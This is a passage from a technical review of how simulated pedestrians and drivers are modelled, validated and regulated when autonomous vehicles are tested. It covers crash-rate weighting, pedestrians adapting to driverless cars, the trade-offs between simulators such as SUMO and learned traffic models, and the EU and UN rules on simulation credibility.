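P(u|s) is the probability that real drivers would choose the actions u in situation s, and q(u|s) is the probability of choosing them in the simulation. A run's weight is the product of the ratios P/q at each step, so even small differences compound. If the ratio is 0.9 at each of 100 steps, the weight is about 0.00003. When weights vary this much between runs, a few runs can dominate the estimate and make it unreliable.

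Feng and colleagues reduced this problem by making only selected drivers, at selected moments, more likely to perform a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in front of the tested car. A neural network learned how much to raise that likelihood. Safe moments contain almost no information about crashes, so they removed these moments from the training data, which eliminated more than 99% of the time steps.

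On the two-lane highway, this raised the raw crash rate about 20,000 times, from 1.58 per 10 million tests to 3.21 per 1,000. After weighting, the estimate matched the rate in ordinary simulated traffic to within the precision of the tests, and it took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million. The researchers also drove a real car on two test tracks while it responded to virtual traffic. They needed 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, roughly 100,000 times fewer than they calculated ordinary traffic would require. Across all their experiments, the method was about 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic.

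This is strong evidence that the weighting works, since the researchers checked it against 234 million simulated tests in ordinary traffic. But that traffic was also modelled, and weighting preserves any errors in the model. The other road users were all vehicles, so the study provides no evidence about pedestrians.

The same group later tried to make the ordinary traffic more accurate. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, each driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjust the rates of different human errors until the simulated crashes resemble those in crash records. To do this, they assume that doubling the rate of an error doubles the number of crashes it causes. They accept that this is true only for small changes, so they adjust the rates in several rounds.

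The simulated drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The match is close partly because of the tuning. Both rates are also for human drivers among other human drivers, and the same errors might cause more or fewer crashes around a driverless car that brakes earlier or stops in unexpected places.

The group then tested the open-source driving system Autoware and found a weighted crash rate of 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate (*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). An earlier version of the work, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), reports about 3,500 test runs taking around 936 hours. Autoware would still look much worse than human drivers if the traffic model were wrong by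 a factor of ten, but the same error would matter far more for a car whose safety was close to a human driver's.

A separate part of the assessment tests basic competence, including with pedestrians. The researchers vary the pedestrian's distance and walking speed, leave out cases where a collision is unavoidable, and test difficult cases more densely than easy ones. Autoware hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of tests, but never hit one at a crosswalk. An engineer can see from this what needs fixing, but the 79% isn't weighted by how often each case occurs on real streets, so it is not the probability that Autoware would hit a jaywalker there.

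To turn the collision rate from simulated dashes into a risk on real streets, a tester would need to know how often people step out at each distance and speed. Crash records alone can't provide this. Muktadir uses an American database of fatal crashes that includes what pedestrians were doing, but it omits everyone who dashed across safely. Without a count of those people, a tester can at best report a range. For example, if a car hits 2% of simulated pedestrians who dash, and between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 real pedestrians dash, the range is 2 to 20 collisions per million crossings.

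## Can a simulation show how people change once machines are common?

People who meet the same kind of car every day learn how it behaves and may begin to treat it differently. Most simulated pedestrians behave the same way in their thousandth encounter with a driverless car as in their first. A simulation can include such learning, but its designers have to specify how people learn, and there is still little evidence about that.

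### The crossing game

The best-known argument that people will change comes from the planning researcher Adam Millard-Ball. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he compares crossing a road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. He explains that pedestrians today usually give way even when they have the right of way, because a collision would hurt them far more and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A driverless car won't be drunk or distracted, and it follows the law, so a pedestrian can step out and make it stop.

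Suppose that crossing first is worth 1 to a pedestrian, waiting is worth 0 and a collision is worth −100 (these numbers are invented). If p is the chance that the car fails to yield and hits her, stepping out is worth

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 100 = 1 − 101p

This is above zero when p is below 1 in 101, or about 1%. If human drivers fail to yield 2% of the time, stepping out is worth −1.02 and she waits. If driverless cars fail to yield 0.5% of the time, it is worth about 0.5 and she goes. Her behaviour changes because she estimates a lower risk from the car, while her preferences stay the same.

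A whole population would change more gradually. Suppose the value of crossing first varies evenly between 0 and 3, depending on how hurried people are. At a 2% risk, stepping out is worthwhile for anyone who values crossing first at more than 2.04, which is 32% of pedestrians. At a 0.5% risk, it is worthwhile for 83%. A neural network trained on encounters with human drivers could learn the 32% figure perfectly. It would be accurate at first but badly wrong some years later, even if the recordings had no errors. A planner tested with it would have to stop for people far more often on the street than in the simulation.

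This kind of error is easier to correct in a model that separates what a person wants from what she expects. In the crossing game, a tester can lower p without changing anything else. Before deciding, the COMMOTIONS pedestrian also estimates how likely the driver is to yield. A network that turns a traffic scene directly into a movement usually has no separate number for expectations that a tester could adjust.

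The argument also assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars are driverless, as Millard-Ball himself notes in The Drive's *pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell*. A pedestrian who can't tell has to judge by the average car. With failure rates of 2% for human drivers and 0.5% for driverless cars, the average drops below 1 in 101 only when about two thirds of cars are driverless. But today's robotaxis are easy to recognise by their sensors, so people could start to treat them differently much sooner. For the passenger, Millard-Ball says, it would be "like driving down a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old ...", as quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*.

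### What people do around automated vehicles

Some of the largest recent evidence is about drivers. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 25,906 recorded scenes, in which cars cut in front of a Waymo 706 times and in front of an ordinary car nearby 3,172 times. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo and 9.57 metres in front of the others. The difference remained (7.51 against 9.25 metres) in cases where the vehicle behind was moving at 40 to 65 km/h.

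They offer two explanations. Some drivers may deliberately exploit a car that will give way, and others may have come to feel that its smooth braking makes a short gap safe. Either way, they argue that simulators such as SUMO will produce too few close cut-ins in front of an automated car, because the simulators' settings come only from studies of human drivers.

The comparison is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. The typical car cutting in front of the Waymo was travelling 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, compared with a difference of 3.8 km/h in the other group. A faster car pulls away after merging and so needs less room. Alhuraish and colleagues read the speed difference as a sign that drivers expect the Waymo to accommodate them, but it could also explain part of the shorter gap. They acknowledge that the Waymo's tendency to leave more space could matter too. Gaps under 5 metres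 were rarer in front of the Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%), which doesn't suggest widespread bullying. The recordings also don't follow individual drivers over time. Alhuraish and colleagues also cite a field experiment by Soni and colleagues, in which drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when interacting with an automated vehicle.

Early field experiments found that pedestrians behaved much the same around cars that seemed automated as around ordinary cars. *Pedestrians' road crossing behaviour in front of automated vehicles* (Razmi Rad, Homem de Almeida Correia and Hagenzieker, 2020) describes two. In one, 67 pedestrians met a car that seemed to have no driver and mostly reacted normally, although some hesitated when it did something unusual. In the other, 24 people needed about the same gap to cross whether or not the car appeared to be automated. These results are weak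 evidence against Millard-Ball's prediction, which is about people who have learned that automated cars will stop, because the pedestrians in these experiments had probably never met an automated car before.

Razmi Rad and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 60 people guided a figure across a road on a computer screen. Familiarity with automated vehicles and trust in them helped predict who crossed. But familiarity meant knowledge of the technology, ranging from never having heard of it to working in the field, rather than experience of meeting such cars on the street.

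In a larger study, *Wait or cross?*, Ye, Che and colleagues (2026) showed 603 people virtual-reality videos of automated truck convoys and asked when they would cross. On average, people watched five gaps before choosing one and accepted a gap of about 5.35 seconds. Perceived risk influenced that choice most, and people who trusted automated trucks more saw less risk.

Both experiments compare different people at one time. Someone who trusts machines may always have been a bold pedestrian, so neither experiment shows that meeting cars that yield makes a person bolder. Following the same people for months would give better evidence. A robotaxi company could also return to the same crossings every year and compare how often people step out in front of its cars and in front of human drivers.

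The cars change as well, so people may be learning about behaviour that the next software update will remove. In late 2024 a *Washington Post* columnist, Geoffrey Fowler, recorded more than a dozen Waymos failing to stop for him at a crosswalk in one week, according to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. Waymo told him that its software estimates whether a pedestrian will cross. A year later, Bindley (2025), in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, described illegal U-turns and cars that accelerate hard the moment a light turns green. These are journalists' observations and not measured rates, but they are a good reason to doubt that driverless cars will always yield to pedestrians.

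### How trust grows and breaks

Some researchers have tried to model how trust changes with experience. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), participants reported their trust in an automated vehicle after each intersection. Trust grew at first and fell when the vehicle became unreliable. It grew again once the vehicle was reliable, but more slowly than at the start. Participants differed so much that the researchers doubt a single model can describe everyone.

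*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021) puts the process into an equation:

next trust = α × present trust + β + random variation

The model rates trust from 1 to 7 and changes it according to the incident, whether the car can handle it and whether the person takes over the driving, so it describes someone inside the car. *Trust-Aware Control of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Interactions with Human Drivers* (2022) proposes a similar model for a driver in another vehicle. A pedestrian can't take over the driving, so a tester can't simply reuse the first model's numbers for pedestrians.

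Even simple counting can produce trust that recovers slowly. Suppose the pedestrian in the crossing game starts as if she had seen 1 failure in 50 encounters, so she estimates a failure rate of 2%. She watches from the kerb and adds each new encounter to her count. After 52 driverless cars have yielded, her estimate is 1 in 102, and she begins to step out. If the next car fails to yield, her estimate rises to 2 in 103, and another 100 cars have to yield before she steps out again.

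A tester could use a rule like this to simulate the same crossing early and late in a city's experience with robotaxis, but the timing would be little more than a guess. A pedestrian who starts with 10 failures in 500 encounters also has an estimate of 2%, but she needs to see 511 cars yield instead of 52. Real people also learn from friends and the news, so one widely reported crash might undo the effect of hundreds of uneventful encounters.

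### When pedestrians and cars learn together

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a simulated pedestrian and a simulated car learn by trial and error and have to adjust to each other. This resembles how people and machines might adapt on real streets, but the outcome depends heavily on the rewards and on what the pedestrian can do. In *Modeling Interactions of Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, the pedestrian learns to cross as quickly as possible without risking a collision. Once it starts walking, it keeps the same speed to the other side, so it can't learn to put a foot in the road, see whether the car slows, and step back if the car doesn't.

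In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving Under Pedestrian Behavioral Uncertainty*, Aryan, Raghupathruni and colleagues (2026) trained a car and 12 pedestrians together for about two years of simulated time. They also trained a car among scripted pedestrians who never waited.

| Car | Collisions with pedestrians who never wait | Collisions with pedestrians who learned |
|---|---|---|
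| Trained among scripted pedestrians | 20% | 16% |
| Trained together with pedestrians | 16% | 14% |

The researchers describe the pedestrians' waiting as emergent, meaning it arose through learning. But the pedestrians received a small bonus for waiting near a fast-approaching car. They might have learned to wait from the collision penalty alone, and retraining them without the bonus would show whether they do.

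These pedestrians also can't learn to jaywalk more often when the car reliably stops, which Millard-Ball predicts people will do. They choose only whether to go or wait. When one decides to go, the software determines at random whether she jaywalks, with a probability of up to 25% that depends on a fixed personality trait.

Aryan and colleagues changed the jaywalking rate by hand. The car hit someone in 15% of runs with no jaywalking, in 18% when 30% of crossings were jaywalking, and in 28% when half were. This is probably the most useful result for a tester worried about adaptation, because it shows how often the car would hit someone if jaywalking rose by a given amount. It doesn't show whether jaywalking will rise, and the researchers say they aren't claiming that real pedestrians optimise in this way.

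The risk a simulated pedestrian will accept depends on the rewards researchers choose. In the Leeds researchers' joint model, described in *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, a pedestrian gets 40 points for arriving, minus half a point per second, and loses 40 for a collision. If stepping out now saves her five seconds, she gains 2.5 points. A collision leaves her about 80 points worse off than a safe arrival, so if the smaller rewards are ignored, stepping out is the better choice when the risk of a collision is below about 3%. The pedestrian in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* also gets 40 points for success but loses 120 for a collision. If her time were worth the same, her limit would be about 1.6%. The Leeds pedestrian would accept twice the risk because her collision penalty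 is smaller. The Leeds group chose 40 because it led to reasonable crossing behaviour in early tests.

Two simpler versions of the Leeds model produced pedestrians who always crossed before the car. This looks like Millard-Ball's prediction, but it happened because walking fast took those pedestrians no effort. When the researchers added limits on movement, the car sometimes went first. They compared the models with 34 recorded encounters at one crossing. Each person appeared only once, so a good match with those recordings is no evidence about how people change.

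The training is also a poor model of how people learn. A simulated pedestrian can learn from being run over thousands of times, and its way of making decisions normally stays fixed after training. Orfanou, Vlahogianni and Yannis, who reviewed machine-learning models of encounters between pedestrians and driverless cars, stress that reinforcement learning needs careful reward design and that researchers have little data on how real automated vehicles move. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) builds realistic behaviour into the reward, so its results look realistic partly because they were designed to. A much stronger test would set the rewards using encounters with human drivers, then check whether the model predicts how pedestrians later behave around robotaxis.

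### Habit, custom and law

Pedestrians who wait out of habit may keep waiting long after cars start always yielding, which is a reason to doubt Scientific American's prediction, in its account of the crossing game, that "local customs will be irrelevant" by then. Ye and colleagues cite a roadside survey of 400 people at places with no crossing facilities, in which habit and attitude were the main influences on whether people intended to cross. In their own truck experiment, people who often broke traffic rules accepted shorter gaps, while those who were considerate to other road users waited for longer ones.

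Habits may only delay the change, since children who grow up among driverless cars will form their habits around those cars. In UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, Millard-Ball suggests that driverless cars could also change norms "because of how safe people feel".

Law could have a faster effect. Millard-Ball mentions fences along the pavement and stricter enforcement against jaywalking as ways to keep traffic moving, but also suggests that cities might give pedestrians more of the street. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* lists acceptance, authority, separation and culture as possible responses.

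Even modest enforcement can reverse the decision in the crossing game. With a 0.5% risk, stepping out is worth 0.495 to the pedestrian. If she also faces a 5% chance of a fine, and she dislikes the fine ten times as much as she likes crossing first, her expected loss from the fine is 0.5, so she waits again. Pedestrians could therefore be bold in one city and patient in another with the same fleet, and a tester would need a different simulated population for each city.

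## How much realism does a test need, and how is it justified?

A simulated person needs to be realistic only in the ways that can change the result of the test. If a tester wants to know whether a car's cameras can detect a pedestrian in a dark coat, the simulation has to reproduce her clothing but not her reasons for crossing. If the tester wants to know how often the car will hit someone in a particular city, nearly everything about the people has to be realistic, including how many of them are in a hurry. So a developer has to decide what a test is for before choosing its simulated people, and then show that they are realistic enough for that purpose.

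### Four kinds of realism

Realism of appearance is about what the car's sensors pick up, such as a person's shape and clothing. Realism of motion is about how a body or vehicle moves, for example how quickly a pedestrian can stop. Realism of decision is about whether and when people go, wait or turn back. Realism of population is about how common different kinds of people and behaviour are.

In official track tests, simulated people have to look realistic to the car but don't need to make decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, allows testers to replace road users with dummies that have the characteristics relevant to the car's sensors, such as cameras or laser scanners. In one test, a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h (about 1.4 metres per second). The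 dummy can follow a script because the test checks whether the car detects it and avoids a collision.

Planners tested in nuPlan receive the positions, speeds and headings of other road users instead of images. A simulated pedestrian therefore doesn't have to look realistic, but she does have to make realistic decisions, because they can change the planner's score. When someone enters the road half a second ahead of the car, however, she has already made her decision and only her motion matters. A test of radio messages between vehicles may need little more than a realistic number of cars. Lemmer and colleagues cite such communication systems as a case where simple traffic-flow models are good enough.

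Realistic graphics do not make a simulated pedestrian's decisions believable, but existing simulation tools focus mainly on graphical realism, according to Rahmani and colleagues. Zenzic (2022), a British organisation for self-driving vehicles, treats the scenery and the moving road users as separate validation tasks. It checked the scenery by comparing laser scans of a real place with the simulated copy, which is a good test of walls and kerbs but gives no evidence about how realistic the simulated people are.

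### Matching the person to the test

| Purpose | Suitable simulated people | Realism that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Regression testing | Scripted people, or reactive people with fixed random seeds | Whatever triggers the behaviour being tested |
| Finding failures | Large numbers of rule-based people, and adversarial people | Motion, and enough warning for the car to avoid a collision |
| Comparing planners | Several different kinds of reactive people | Decisions |
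| Estimating risk | Agent-modelled people, checked against real behaviour | Decisions and population |

Regression testing means repeating the same tests after every software change to check that nothing has got worse. Crude models of people are often acceptable here because the tester is comparing the car with its own earlier version. Log replay can also work, but only while the new version drives almost the same path as the recorded car.

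Lemmer and colleagues put speed and variety ahead of accuracy when searching for failures, because the search has to cover an enormous number of situations. They recommend simple traffic-flow models for this stage. Once the search has picked out the important situations, they put accuracy first, since there are far fewer runs and each one has to be believable. For these final tests they prefer models that represent specific features of human driving, such as reaction time or the way drivers anticipate one another.

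Splitting the work this way saves a lot of computing, but the detailed model is run only on situations that the simple one has found. If the simple pedestrians never leave the crosswalk, the final tests won't show how the car handles someone who steps out between parked cars, however detailed the pedestrian model is.

In 2022, Lemmer and colleagues also considered models learned from data mostly unsuitable for testing. One of their objections, that testers couldn't adjust the behaviour of such models, is now out of date, because testers can set BehaviorBench's network to simulate a cautious or an aggressive driver. Their other objection, that learned models are reliable only in situations resembling their training data, still holds.

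When a test compares two versions of the same planner, an error in the simulated people plausibly affects both equally and cancels out. It may not cancel out between planners of different types, and it did not for PDM-Closed and PlanTF in the nuPlan experiments. A ranking that holds across several driver models is therefore much more convincing than a large lead with only one.

Estimating risk requires the most realism, because any error in how often simulated pedestrians step out directly affects the estimate. When a test compares two planners, the same error can cancel out because it affects both.

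### Scale, fidelity and control

Testers want to run millions of encounters, have lifelike people in all of them, and control what each person does. Improving one of these often makes another worse. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (December 2025) illustrates this trade-off by comparing SUMO, whose drivers follow rules, with learned models. The researchers used the eight-second Sim Agents test, then ran some of the simulators for 60 seconds.

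| Simulator | Realism score over 8 seconds | Collision rate over 60 seconds | Off-road rate over 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.751 | 0.35% | 2.06% |
| TrafficBots v1.5 | 0.699 | 25.07% | 15.26% |
| SUMO | 0.653 | 0.47% | 0.73% |

SUMO had the lowest realism score of the seven simulators in the eight-second comparison. In the best of its 32 simulated futures, road users were an average of 5.8 metres from their recorded positions, compared with 1.5 metres for SMART. But TrafficBots, which scored higher than SUMO over eight seconds, became very unrealistic over a minute. The longer a learned model runs, the further it drifts into situations unlike its training data, a problem called covariate shift, while SUMO's drivers follow the same rules throughout.

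The paper concludes that SUMO is more stable over long periods than representative learned simulators. That is clearly true of TrafficBots, but only partly true of SMART, which left the road more often than SUMO but had slightly fewer collisions. SMART also made some obvious mistakes. In one scene, after about 50 seconds, cars turning left failed to give way to oncoming traffic and several collided. SMART seems the better choice for a short test of one encounter, but on a long drive across a city, SUMO's lower off-road rate may matter more than its crude movements.

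SUMO has fewer than 100 adjustable settings, while this version of SMART has about 8 million parameters. Parameter count does not measure speed, though, and some learned models, such as Chang and colleagues' small networks, are fast.

The stronger argument for few settings is that an engineer can understand them. SUMO has separate settings for a driver's reaction time, preferred gap and eagerness to change lanes, so a tester can create an impatient driver by changing a few numbers. The settings can also vary at random between drivers. In one scene where a light turned yellow, the same car drove through in two runs and stopped in a third.

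Rules that engineers can read still need a lot of work. By default, SUMO would make a car parked at the roadside drive off as soon as the simulation began, and a car waiting slightly past the stop line accelerate into the junction on red. The researchers added commands to hold these cars still. Such mistakes are easy to find and fix, but each fix covers only a situation that someone has noticed.

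SUMO's drivers can't creep forward to show that they want to go, or make a three-point turn. Its pedestrians keep to pavements and crossings, so they can't jaywalk or wander across a car park. A tester interested in pedestrians should give these limits more weight than the difference between 0.653 and 0.751.

The researchers suggest combining the two approaches, using rules to keep traffic on the road and learned models to make its movements lifelike. SemanticPlan's drivers already combine approaches in this way, pairing a language model with conventional software.

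### Repeating a run and explaining it

Lemmer and colleagues argue that only deterministic models are suitable for validation, because the same starting conditions must always give the same result. This seems too strict, since a simulated pedestrian who always makes the same choice can't show how the car copes with the range of choices real people make. The European Commission's rules are more useful because they allow random models but require the manufacturer to measure how much the results vary and be able to repeat any run exactly.

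Saving the random seed is enough to repeat a run with unchanged software, but after a software change the same seed may no longer produce the same behaviour in the simulated people. Suppose they all draw from a single sequence of random numbers. If the car now brakes earlier and one pedestrian makes an extra decision, she uses a number that would have gone to the next person, and everybody after her behaves differently. Giving each person a separate sequence avoids most of this problem.

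Repeating a run exactly shows what happened but may not explain why. Hand-written rules are easy to trace, and with simulated pedestrians like the Leeds ones, the engineer can check the pedestrian's estimate of the car's distance. With a neural network, the engineer may see only the probability assigned to each movement. The best available method is then to change one thing at a time, such as the car's speed, and see when the decision changes. This takes more runs and therefore more computing.

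### Log replay as a training method

Log replay has a bad reputation as a test of interaction, but it can be a good way to train a planner. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, trained a small neural network to drive among replayed road users. It learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for staying close to the recorded human driver. The part of the reward that concerns position is

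r = exp(−α × δ / κ)

δ is the distance between the car and the human driver's position at that moment, and κ is how far the human had travelled since the previous moment. Dividing by κ makes the reward fall less for a given δ at high speed, when the same small steering error moves a car further off course. The setting α controls how quickly the reward falls. Another part of the reward compares the two cars' speeds.

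This reward makes sense only if the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Suppose the human driver braked because another car cut in. If that car reacted to the planner and stayed in its own lane, the planner would have no reason to brake, but the reward would still push it to copy the human. With replay, the car cuts in again, so braking as the human did is still sensible.

Replay is reliable only near the recorded path, so the software ends a training run, with a penalty, if the car strays too far from it. It does the same if the car leaves the road or touches anything. Testers could likewise discard or repeat any replayed run in which the tested car has strayed too far from the recorded path.

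On the Val14 set of nuPlan scenes, DriveMLP matched Flow Planner, the best earlier planner trained by imitation, in log replay (both scored 90.4) and beat it among IDM drivers (86.5 to 83.3). On the hard scenes, DriveMLP's score fell by about two points when the traffic became reactive, while Flow Planner's fell by six. DriveMLP's scores depend mostly on its training method. The same small network trained by ordinary behaviour cloning scored 53.6 in replay and 32.4 among IDM drivers.

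Canevaro and colleagues suspect that planners trained by plain imitation learn to use the recorded movements of other cars as cues, as the planner in SimNet's tests did. DriveMLP's actions during training affected the situations it faced next, so it may have learned to rely more on its own speed and position.

These results are evidence about training and don't make replay a more valid test. The researchers themselves used reactive traffic to show that their planner had not become dependent on replay. That traffic followed the IDM, which can inflate planners' scores, so the score of 86.5 may be too high.

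### More detail for the people nearest the car

In a street with 50 people, only a few are likely to affect the car in the next several seconds. A tester can use a detailed model for those few and a simple one for everyone else. Suppose the simulation updates ten times a second, and each update takes 20 milliseconds of computing for a detailed person and 0.1 milliseconds for a simple one (these numbers are invented). With 50 detailed people, each update takes 1,000 milliseconds, so the simulation runs ten times slower than real time. With five detailed people and 45 simple ones, it takes

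5 × 20 + 45 × 0.1 = 104.5 milliseconds

and the simulation runs at almost real time.

*nuPlan-R* uses a similar design, in which only the most relevant cars react. If too few cars reacted, that would explain why its scores stayed so close to those from log replay. So the rule for choosing the important people can matter as much as the model that controls them.

Distance alone is a poor rule for deciding which simulated people matter in a test. A pedestrian 60 metres ahead of a car moving at 25 metres per second is 2.4 seconds away, while someone five metres behind the car may be irrelevant. Time to arrival is a better rule, but it can still miss people who matter indirectly, such as a cyclist who makes an oncoming driver swerve.

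Switching between models can also create errors. In Pekkanen and colleagues' model, a pedestrian gathers evidence from the moment she sees the car. If the software switches her to this model only when the car is two seconds away, she misses the earlier period in which she might have decided to cross, and the simulation will contain too few early crossings. The software therefore has to switch to the detailed model before the decision begins, and it should keep using that model until the encounter ends.

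A tester can check a design that mixes detailed and simple simulated people by rerunning a few hundred encounters with everyone modelled in full detail. If collisions, near misses and delays stay about the same, the mixed design is probably safe to use for that test.

### Why common simulators still use simple rules

Better models of people have existed for years, but common simulators have been slow to adopt them. One reason is that simple rules already capture important features of traffic as a whole, as Rahmani and colleagues accept, and many users need nothing more. Another is that each simulator has its own way of passing information to a model, so a researcher who writes a better driver model for one usually has to rewrite part of it for the next.

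Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture*, use two existing standards to connect an agent model to a simulator. The Open Simulation Interface (OSI) is a common format for messages about roads and road users. The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) is a standard for packaging a model so that different programs can run it. At every step, the simulator sends the model the positions of nearby road users, the layout of the lanes and the state of the traffic lights. The model calculates an acceleration, a steering curve and its vehicle's next position, and returns that position to the simulator.

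The researchers ran the same packaged driver, without changes, in CARLA and two other simulators, OpenPASS and CarMaker. They also put 20 of these drivers into a busy simulated junction for 60 seconds, and all reached their destinations without a collision or a traffic violation. Computing time rose roughly in line with the number of drivers. Simulating one driver for a minute took about two seconds, so if each extra driver adds the same amount, a simulation with about 30 drivers would run no faster than real time.

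The packaged driver is fairly simple. A modified IDM controls its speed, with separate terms for free driving, following and stopping. The driver begins to slow about ten seconds before it reaches a lower speed limit. Geller and colleagues tested whether it kept its distance, changed lanes smoothly and obeyed the rules, but they did not compare it with human drivers. If a simulated driver never breaks a rule or has a collision, that is good evidence that the software works but weak evidence that it behaves like a person.

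The main benefit of a standard connection is that testers can easily replace one driver model with another while keeping everything else the same. Such replacements are best made within one simulator, since Geller and colleagues warn that differences in timing and vehicle physics between simulators can change exact results.

Their design also models the tested vehicle in the most detail and the surrounding traffic more simply. This is reasonable when the car's sensors and brakes are the main source of uncertainty. When the test is about an encounter with a pedestrian, the pedestrian's decisions may affect the result more than the finest details of the car model.

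### Checking a model for its stated use

The European Commission's rules define validation as measuring how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses of the tool". By this definition, developers can validate a simulated pedestrian only for a particular use. A model might be good enough to predict how long a car will wait at a crossing but useless for predicting how often the car will hit someone.

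The first step is calibration, which means adjusting the model's settings until its behaviour matches observations, for example until simulated pedestrians accept the same gaps in traffic as real ones. A close fit after calibration is weak evidence that the model is realistic, because a model with enough settings can fit almost anything. Larter and colleagues' 98% accuracy is weak evidence for this reason.

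A better check uses held-out data, which are observations that were not used in calibration. If a developer splits the moments of one pedestrian's walk across the road between the calibration and test sets, the test data will closely resemble the data used to fit the model. Holding out all the data from some people tests whether the model works for new people, and holding out a whole crossing site or city tests whether it works in a new place. The COMMOTIONS model passed a fairly demanding version of this check.

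How much error is acceptable depends on how close the result is to the pass threshold. Take an error of 0.38 seconds in crossing times, as in Pekkanen and colleagues' second experiment. Suppose the tester requires a post-encroachment time (PET) of at least 1.5 seconds, and a car passes ahead of a simulated pedestrian with a PET of 1.7 seconds. If a real pedestrian set off 0.38 seconds earlier and the car didn't react, the PET would fall to 1.32 seconds and the car would fail. With a simulated PET of 3 seconds, the same error would leave 2.62 seconds, and the car would still pass comfortably. Individual pedestrians differ from the average by much more than 0.38 seconds, so a real test would need a wider margin.

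Sensitivity analysis shows how much the result depends on things the tester doesn't know. The tester repeats the experiment with different plausible settings, and preferably with a completely different model of people. In Aryan and colleagues' simulation, for example, the collision rate nearly doubled as jaywalking increased. A developer who doesn't know the local rate of jaywalking should report the whole range of results. If the car passes with every plausible kind of pedestrian, a more realistic model is unlikely to change the decision, and the developer can spend the money on something else.

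Comparing a simulation with track tests is useful, but the results are easy to misread. If a car stops two metres from a dummy on the track and two metres from a simulated pedestrian, the simulation probably models the brakes and sensors correctly. But the dummy and the simulated pedestrian both follow a script, so the match doesn't show whether the simulation models human decisions correctly.

Only comparison with real streets can test whether the simulated people are realistic. Collisions are too rare to compare, but hard braking and long waits are common. Suppose a simulation predicts that a car will brake hard 20 times in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, and the real fleet does so 35 times. If the encounters are independent, chance would usually move the count by only about √20, or 4.5, so a difference of 15 is strong evidence that something in the simulation is wrong. The fault might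 be in the pedestrians, the sensors or the mix of streets. Replacing the simulated pedestrians with recorded ones for the first few seconds of each encounter could help show which.

### What the official rules require

The European Commission's rules contain a framework for judging whether a simulation is credible. A manufacturer that uses simulation to support approval has to:

- document the data it used to validate its models, and how it calibrated them
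- explain its assumptions and the resulting limitations
- provide evidence about how much fidelity the models need
- justify the difference it tolerates between simulated and real results
- keep every version of the simulation that produced data for certification.

How thoroughly the manufacturer has to examine a model depends on how much the model influences the result and how badly someone could get hurt if the model is wrong. A pedestrian model that determines whether a simulated car has a collision seems to need the full assessment.

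These requirements apply to "any simulation model", so a manufacturer must justify any simulated pedestrians it relies on, as well as its models of tyres and cameras. But the requirements listed above set no pass mark for human behaviour, such as a maximum difference between simulated and real waiting times, so the manufacturer has to propose a tolerance and defend it to the authority.

Approval also can't rest on simulation alone, because the authority has to carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, some on a track and some on real roads. The tests should confirm, among other things, that the vehicle is reasonably cooperative when it merges into dense traffic or drives near pedestrians and cyclists. A simulation could help show this only if its people respond to the car. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* added rules for automated valet parking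 but did not change the framework for simulations.

A new international regulation requires manufacturers to show that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The vehicle-regulation forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted it on 24 June 2026 as the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It is UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that follows vehicle rules. A companion text, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), combines virtual, track and road tests with a documented safety argument and monitoring after deployment. That monitoring could supply the counts of hard braking and long waits that a developer needs to check simulated people.

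An amendment to the companion text, proposed two weeks before the adoption, would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This could be valuable for models of people, because a manufacturer would have to state, for example, that its simulated pedestrians never turn back halfway across the road.

The details are less settled. Draft guidance on the UN rules covers the credibility of simulations, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the guidance as due for further work in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026) records that a separate effort to introduce virtual testing into other vehicle rules still needed agreement on credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins after a workshop in May. According to London's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft UN text sets no particular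 accuracy threshold. London works for rFpro, which sells simulation software and stands to gain from the new rules, but this reading fits the EU approach of asking manufacturers to justify their own tolerances.

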